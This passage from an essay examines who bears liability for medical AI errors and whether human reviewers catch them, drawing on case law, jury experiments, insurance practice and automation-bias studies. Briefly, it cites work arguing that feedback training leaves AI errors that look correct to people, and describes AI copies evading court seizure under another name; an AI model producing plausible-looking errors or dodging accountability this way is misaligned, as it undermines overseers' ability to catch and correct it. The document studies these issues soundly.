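A law can require a doctor to sign a report without settling who pays if the report is wrong. A patient whose tumour the machine missed could sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that built the machine, and an insurer may end up paying for any of them. The more of this cost these organisations bear, the less a hospital needs a doctor whose main job is to take responsibility.

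### How an English court would judge the doctor

In English law, a doctor can get a diagnosis wrong without being negligent, as long as she took reasonable care. John Bolam was badly injured when a hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and in 1957 he lost his claim against it. Under the Bolam test, doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In the Bolitho case of 1997, the House of Lords held that this opinion must also have a logical basis.

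Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies these tests to a doctor whose machine is more accurate than she is. Suppose the machine and the doctor both miss a tumour on a scan. Berz thinks the doctor has probably acted reasonably if NICE, which issues guidance to the National Health Service, had recommended the machine for that purpose. Her defence is weaker if nobody had tested the machine on similar patients, or if she ignored a symptom that suggested a tumour. If the possible illness is serious and the machine's result comes without an explanation, she may need to order a conventional test as well.

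If the machine flags a tumour and the doctor overrules it, she isn't negligent just because the machine is right more often. In Berz's view she has to follow its advice only if it was suitable for the patient, an authority had endorsed it, and she could understand in clinical terms why it flagged the scan. Even then she can reject the advice for a good reason, such as evidence that the machine does badly on patients from a particular group, but not because of a vague unease.

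Berz is partly proposing how courts should reason, and a judge might give more weight to the machine's record. Both defences also assume that the doctor thought about the case. A doctor with a minute and a half per draft may have no reason to give for accepting or rejecting the machine's conclusion.

Liability for a medical AI's mistake depends largely on whether a court compares the machine to a junior doctor or to a specialist. A consultant who supervises a junior doctor has to check the junior's recommendations, while a GP who refers a patient to a specialist can usually rely on the specialist's answer. The barrister Robert Kellar thinks courts might prefer the specialist comparison, because a doctor often can't tell why a machine produced a given answer. Courts would then look for a way to make the hospital liable. Kellar suggests that Parliament could make hospitals pay for harm from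 medical AI without proof of fault.

Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, expect present law in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm that defective software causes, making them "liability sinks". They propose pooling the risk. Radiologists are divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

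The patient has to prove negligence, which is hard if nobody kept a record of what the machine showed and what the doctor did about it. Berz points out that English courts can hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, but it may take longer than that to discover a missed tumour.

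### How American jurors judge the doctor

An American patient has to prove that the doctor fell short of reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A jury usually decides, after hearing experts hired by each side. Some legal scholars feared that this would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from AI, since juries tend to favour standard care.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Their analysis covers 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm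 after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
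| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among the Americans, each dose scored 0.42 points higher for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it. German doctors gave the AI's support even more weight when the dose was unusual. We can't tell from these modest differences in ratings how many verdicts would change. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice as about equally reasonable, so the feared penalty for accepting unusual advice didn't appear. When it recommended the standard dose, the groups rated rejecting its advice as less reasonable than accepting it.

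The penalty for overruling the machine looks larger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

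| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The machine's mistake gave the radiologist little protection unless participants were also told how often its all-clears were wrong. If the machine was right, the radiologist was much worse off. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that never makes a mistake.

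Error rates matter because even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Berz gives the example of a breast-screening test that finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, the test correctly flags nine out of 1,000 women and wrongly flags 89. A radiologist who dismisses a flag therefore has a good chance of being right, but a jury will hear about it only if she was wrong.

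Bernstein's team then tried changing how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the follow-up study, which had 282 participants and appeared in March 2026. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly overruled it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care. When she had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer, 53% thought so.

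This protection would be expensive, because most of the saving in the imaging department described earlier comes from doctors not reading the scans. Agreeing with the machine would be cheaper. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists already have reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. Garicano and Catalini expect people to be paid for their judgement because of liability, but liability could also discourage doctors from using it.

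Participants in all these experiments read short summaries and didn't hear witnesses or argue with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle out of court. The results are also a poor guide to England, where judges decide medical negligence cases without a jury.

### Fault that belongs to a machine

Jurors may also blame the machine, although no court can make it pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports an experiment in which 199 Americans each judged two of four invented cases. The cases involved a kidnapping that fraudsters faked with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

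About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them began with the same division for the leaked manuscript, giving the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. They did different things with the AI's share:

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

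The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. The second divided it among the others in proportion to their existing fault. The third gave it to the victim and the user, and also reduced the deployer's own share. The researchers call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user. This happened in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, but the victim or user got more than a proportional share in only 27%.

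The lower figure seems the better guide to whether people shield deployers. A juror who spreads the AI's share evenly isn't singling anyone out, and in two of the four cases the researchers described the deployer as having done nothing to cause the harm. If the machine were a scan reader, the hospital would be the deployer and the doctor would be the user. The experiment didn't include a doctor, and jurors might expect more of a doctor than of an ordinary user.

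Small changes in fault can have large financial effects, which the researchers call "liability cliffs". Suppose a victim loses $100,000. Under ordinary comparative negligence, a victim who is 50% at fault still gets $50,000. In some American states, that victim gets nothing, but one who is 49% at fault gets $51,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Defendants can also face a cliff where liability is "joint and several". A hospital that is 10% at fault may then have to pay the entire award if the software company that is 90% at fault has gone bankrupt.

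The researchers explained these rules to some participants, gave them a calculator that showed who would pay what, and asked for a final division of fault. Participants moved fault across a cliff in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only rules without cliffs. Across all the rules, the researchers estimate that explaining a cliff made an outcome favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely. One participant cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% by assuming a fact that wasn't in the case.

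The researchers propose joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI carelessly, so that victims can collect from whichever of them can pay. This would help victims when blame falls on a user who has no money, but it could also leave a well-insured doctor paying for a bankrupt developer's mistakes.

### Rules that make organisations answer

California passed AB 316 to stop defendants from blaming the machine. The bill created Civil Code section 1714.46, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Under it, people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, presents the law as a simple guardrail that will last as the technology changes.

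The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban on blaming the machine "narrow but targeted", and it does seem narrow. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about fares, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. AB 316 also doesn't say who should pay. A hospital can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that the doctor was more at fault, and the doctor, as a user, can't blame the machine either.

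The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does more for patients. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A patient injured by a defective scan reader can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. If the doctor's carelessness contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the doctor or the hospital. The manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid this liability.

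A hospital that only buys the machine isn't liable under the Directive, although the patient can still sue the hospital for negligence. But the Directive treats a hospital as a manufacturer if it builds a scan reader for its own use, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control.

The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, which means it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A machine that misses 1% of tumours when doctors miss 3% may not be defective, even if it missed this patient's tumour. The Directive makes a defect easier to prove in some cases. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if an obvious malfunction did the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect is likely, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

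A survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted national laws to implement the Directive and eight other countries as having published bills. Most of the countries it compared let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but Finland's draft doesn't. If a machine fails in a way nobody has seen before, this difference could decide whether the patient gets any compensation.

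The Directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a client who loses money through a faulty machine-drafted contract or audit would need another kind of claim. Product liability therefore relieves doctors and engineers more than lawyers and auditors, whose mistakes mostly cost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client.

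The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. In October 2026 the parliament's centrist parties disagreed about reviving such rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In the United States, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI.

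### When the person on the spot is immune

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the government has authorised a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives while the self-driving feature is on. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator instead. The person still has to make sure, for example, that the car is insured and that children wear seat belts. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer pays people injured while the car was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

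Under the Act, a car qualifies only if it can drive safely and legally without supervision. Otherwise, the person at the wheel has the ordinary responsibilities of a driver. The Act doesn't allow for someone who barely supervises the machine but takes the blame for it, which is roughly the position of a doctor who signs 800 drafts a week.

The handover remains a weak point, as it was on Air France Flight 447. The car can signal the person to take over, and their immunity ends soon afterwards whether or not they have done so. The Act requires the car to give them enough time, but somebody has to decide how much time a person who was reading a book needs.

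Parliament made it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information. The company must also name an individual responsible for that information, who can be prosecuted too. The Act therefore shifts possible guilt from thousands of drivers to a few people inside companies.

Medicine has a similar arrangement for some tests that work without a specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should do the same. The doctor who orders the test still has to use it on suitable patients and act on the result.

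In the trial that led to its approval, IDx-DR found about 87% of the patients who had the disease. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients tested have it, so the machine misses 26. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a successful claim of $500,000, liability adds $13 to the cost of each test, which is low enough for a company to include in its fee. The calculation is harder for a machine that reads every kind of scan, because its maker knows less about which mistakes it will make and how much each would cost.

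### What insurers will cover

A company can promise to pay for its machine's errors, but its ability to cover large losses depends on its insurance. Insurers are used to doctors making mistakes independently. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 doctors, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects about ten claims, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. If all the doctors use the same machine, there might instead be a one-in-1,000 chance each year that it fails and causes a $1 million claim against every one of them. The expected cost is still $1,000 per doctor, but in a year when the machine fails, the insurer owes $10 billion.

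This helps to explain why some insurers have tried to exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do so. Berkley's exclusion, written for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors, would apply to claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Since January 2026 insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general business policies. Professional malpractice is usually insured separately from those policies, so the Verisk exclusions affect doctors less than Berkley's could.

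Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot that was right 95% of the time fell to 85%, the policy could pay, but the original 5% error rate wouldn't trigger it. This makes sense for the insurer, which can measure a decline, but the expected errors can also harm patients.

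Insurance exclusions for AI could help professionals keep their jobs. If a hospital can insure a doctor's mistakes but not a machine's, it has a good reason to put a doctor's name on every report. But this only works while insurers don't closely examine how the doctor reached the diagnosis. Wording like Berkley's would exclude the doctor's claim too if she had used AI. If insurers adopted such wording widely, hospitals would have to bear the risk themselves, find specialised cover or go back to reading scans without the machine.

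### Suing the machine

Some legal scholars and AI researchers want to make AI systems answerable in their own right. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes maritime law as its model. A ship can cause a lot of damage while its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. The paper applies this idea to an imagined AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the AI had a registered identity, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

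However, a court can keep a ship from sailing by arresting it, whereas a copy of seized software could carry on working under another name. Seizing the machine's money would still compensate victims, but it would punish the copy only if the copy needed that money.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that it may be impossible to say which AI did something, because an AI can copy itself, split, merge with others or disappear. The paper proposes an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. The company could hold property and face lawsuits. It could act only through a secure digital certificate, so every action would be traceable to the company and its human owners. A court would take money and computing power from the company instead of trying to punish a particular copy. AI systems that needed those resources for their goals would then have reason to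 avoid causing harm, and to share control only with systems that had the same goals.

This answers part of the objection, but it assumes that the systems plan ahead and can't easily get resources elsewhere. The judgment-proof problem also remains. If an A-corp with $100,000 causes $1 million of harm, its victims can collect at most a tenth of their losses from it, and a copy of the same AI could go on running another A-corp with new money. Compulsory insurance would help, but the insurer would then cover most of the loss. A-corps make the most sense where no responsible firm exists. A patient can already sue a hospital, which has assets to pay damages, and so gains little from being able to sue the AI that reads its scans.

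Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, propose that when nobody can separate what the person did from what the AI did, the business should pay, under strict liability or a no-fault scheme. The court then wouldn't need to trace the mistake.

### What a firm can take over

Compensation is the easiest part of accountability to shift from doctors to firms, and patients would often benefit. A firm usually has more money than a doctor, and a no-fault scheme means patients don't have to prove who made the mistake. Firms can take over much of the deterrence too. A developer that pays for every missed tumour has a reason to improve the machine, whereas the jury experiments suggest that threatening the doctor may only make her agree with the machine. But a firm can't go to prison, which is presumably why the Automated Vehicles Act requires companies to name an individual.

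Responsibility for explaining an error is harder to transfer than responsibility for paying for it. Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has paid for personal injuries regardless of fault, and in return injured people generally can't sue for compensatory damages. The scheme covers injuries from medical treatment, yet a Health and Disability Commissioner still investigates patients' complaints, and doctors can still face a disciplinary tribunal. Paying patients evidently didn't remove the need for someone to find out what happened and explain it.

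People disagree about whether a firm could give that explanation without the doctor who signed. An investigator with good records might explain a machine's error better than a doctor who spent 90 seconds on the scan. But Berz wants the clinician to remain the legally accountable decision-maker, able to explain why she accepted or rejected the machine's advice. Doctors would then have to do more than sign, because they would need to examine each case closely enough to have reasons.

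Moral blame is also disputed, because a firm that pays for harm isn't necessarily at fault for it, just as a guarantor who pays a loan isn't necessarily at fault for the default. Much of the blame may belong to whoever bought the machine and set the minute and a half. But participants in the radiology experiments weren't asked about such people, and most found against the radiologist who overruled a correct machine.

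Even if patients insist that a person explain the machine's mistakes and take the blame, this may not keep many doctors employed. If a hospital's machine seriously harms 20 patients a year and a doctor spends ten hours investigating each case and meeting the family, the work takes 200 hours, or about a tenth of one doctor's working year.

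## Whether a human reviewer can catch the machine's errors

A doctor who signs a machine's reports does more than take the blame if she also catches some of its mistakes. But she can also make a correct report wrong, and she has more chances to do this when the machine is more accurate.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the machine gets a fraction e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a fraction c of those errors, and wrongly overrides a fraction f of the machine's correct answers. The error rate after review is

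e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the mistakes she misses, and the second covers the mistakes she adds. Review reduces errors only if ce is greater than (1 − e)f.

Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 of a machine's reports at 30 seconds each, which takes 8.3 hours. The machine is wrong in 2% of them, and she catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct reports. She corrects eight of the 20 errors and introduces about ten new ones, so her review raises the total from 20 to about 22.

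If c and f stay the same, review does more damage as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Review helps only if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 22 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 16 | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 11 | 0.08% |

In practice f would probably fall too, because a reviewer who expects few errors overrides the machine less often. But by overriding it less often, she would probably also catch fewer errors.

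The formula also counts all errors equally. If the eight errors she corrects are missed tumours and the ten she adds are false alarms, most patients would think the review worthwhile. A hospital can weight the two kinds of error differently, but it still has to know c and f, and few hospitals measure either.

### When the machine gives bad advice

Researchers often measure automation bias by planting errors in a machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' first choice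 of diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did even worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

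| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Deferring too much isn't the only way to go wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer and sources of a system called CORA and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the machine clearly helped them. Whether they helped the machine is a different question, which the published counts make it possible to answer:

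| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer was right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer was wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored about five points higher by always copying it. In the formula, e was 12.5%, c was 34% and f was 10%. Review would have helped only if f had been below 5%.

Most of the damage came from doctors sticking with their own wrong answers, which happened in 61 of the 67 cases where a doctor rejected a correct answer from CORA. Only 17 cases involved a doctor abandoning a correct answer because CORA disagreed. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of machines might therefore have made their results worse.

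Doctors found it harder to reject a mistake by CORA when they thought one of its cited sources supported the mistake. When doctors had the right answer and CORA didn't, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA's answer. If they thought a source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Checking that a report has plausible references may therefore reassure a reviewer about the errors that matter most.

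### When errors are rare

The planted errors made the machines in Pakistan and in Dratsch's experiment wrong in 30–50% of the cases where they could err. No hospital would buy a machine that erred so often, and people are worse at spotting rarer errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people watching for a signal miss it more often when it is rare and when they have been watching for a long time.

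In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 known cancers to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. They missed only 12% when cancers made up half of the images. So a trial with many planted errors probably overstates the share a reviewer would catch in ordinary work.

Rare errors don't always mislead people. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. Only 12 met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. But the pathologists knew they were in a trial, and some of them might have made the same mistakes without the model.

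Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of their patients with the notes of doctors who didn't, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but we can infer little from this about whether they would have noticed its mistakes.

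The remaining errors may also get harder to spot as machines improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training an AI on human feedback rewards answers that look correct to people, so the errors that survive will be the kind people miss. Consistent with this, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that users gave no sign of noticing 79% of the AI's failures in 100,000 chatbot conversations. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the replies with ones from newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this way.

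### People and machines compared with machines alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. For every 100 cases, the people in the team changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

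Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using almost entirely different studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the earlier analysis. Results varied a lot between studies. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but a reviewer who checks everything the machine has done isn't dividing the work that way.

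AutoAnalysis is itself an example of the new division of labour. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and state that they take full responsibility for the result.

Some older findings no longer hold. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 doctors in which access to GPT-4 raised diagnostic scores only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could have been chance. Later trials found real gains. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

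The comparison with the machine alone has changed less. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it in Goh's trial, and Everett's team found no clear advantage for doctors with AI over the AI alone. There are exceptions, such as *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which students using a language model did better than either the students or the model alone. But the models in all these trials are weaker than today's, so the error rate, e, will have fallen since. The lower e is, the fewer correct answers a reviewer can override before the review makes the results worse.

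### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported that the Cigna doctors described earlier spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, so rejecting more than 300,000 claims took them only about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 rejections. At that speed, both c and f in the formula are close to zero, and the error rate for patients is about the same as the computer's.

Many states required a doctor to review such rejections, but Cigna's doctors barely did, because careful review would have made the system unprofitable. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per rejection, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system. It expected to reject 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than a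 careful review would have cost.

Cigna then relied on patients to find the mistakes. It estimated that 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary, even though the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

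Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna says that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the company's policy before approving a rejection. Some of the rejections may well have been right. If a test is never appropriate for a particular diagnosis, reading the whole file wouldn't change the answer.

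In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves but let them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Cigna had argued that its doctors met the health plans' requirements because they were the ones using the algorithm, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge, who was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, rejected a reading of the plans that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Arguments over whether the case can cover other patients will run into 2027.

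### Twice as much code

Cigna's case shows that a review can be a formality, but it doesn't show what happens to quality when a company cuts back on real reviews. Some evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked developers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that output per developer had doubled by April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

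The number of changes rose much faster than the number of people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer went on commenting on about three changes a month and approved twice as many as before without comment.

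Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise. If reviewers had been catching many serious errors, more would probably have gotten through once they looked less closely. Perhaps the reviewers hadn't been catching much, the automated reviews caught errors just as well, or the AI made fewer errors than the developers had.

He and his colleagues warn that reverts are a poor measure of quality, because they miss many defects and anything that makes code harder to maintain later. Bug fixes per developer also grew more than overall output, though it isn't clear whether the bugs were old or new. Their evidence is stronger against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline. It is still a problem for the view that software firms will need people mainly to check what AI writes, because this firm went without much of that checking and had no obvious reason to regret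 it.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically a somewhat smaller share of changes that did. For changes by people running fleets of AI agents, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

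Even when people still review a machine's work, they may not find many of its errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

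### Whether being accountable makes people check

Garicano's argument and the model in which firms pay experts to verify a machine's work suggest that people check more carefully if they have something to lose. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a mild version of this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), where students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid.

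Whether reviewers catch errors seems to depend partly on what they are held accountable for. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many claims they had handled in the system, which made them accountable for volume. A hospital that tracks how many reports a doctor signs, but not how many errors she catches, gives her the same incentive.

Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and others, telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, or they may have felt responsible because they were already careful people. Either way, an employer may not be able to create that feeling by requiring a signature.

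Most of the evidence on signatures comes from auditing. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) studied Britain's requirement that an individual partner sign the audit report. They found signs that audits improved afterwards. For example, companies made fewer accounting adjustments of the kind managers use to flatter profits, and auditors issued more qualified opinions, in which they object to something in the accounts. Audit fees also rose. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful.

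In 2017, American regulators began requiring audit firms to name, in a public filing, the partner who led each audit. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared affected companies with others and found no clear improvement in audit quality. Partners could already lose their careers over a bad audit, so publishing their names may have added little, and being named is a weaker step than signing the audit report.

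So accountability can improve checking, but it can't supply the time or knowledge to do it. A doctor with 30 seconds per report can't catch an error that takes three minutes to find, however much she stands to lose. The malpractice experiments described earlier suggest that she might protect herself by agreeing with the machine, which would lower f but also c.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers also need to know how to do the work they are checking. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this skill comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the system was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

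That is a drop of about a fifth within months. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. It also measured how well doctors found polyps on their own rather than how well they caught the AI's mistakes, though spotting a polyp the machine has missed presumably takes the same skill.

The effect on learners could be worse, because they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a language model as an answer engine may not learn to form their own diagnoses. The evidence from education is mixed. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, cite one 2025 study in which people did worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped students learn. The effect probably depends more on how trainees use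 the machine than on whether they use it.

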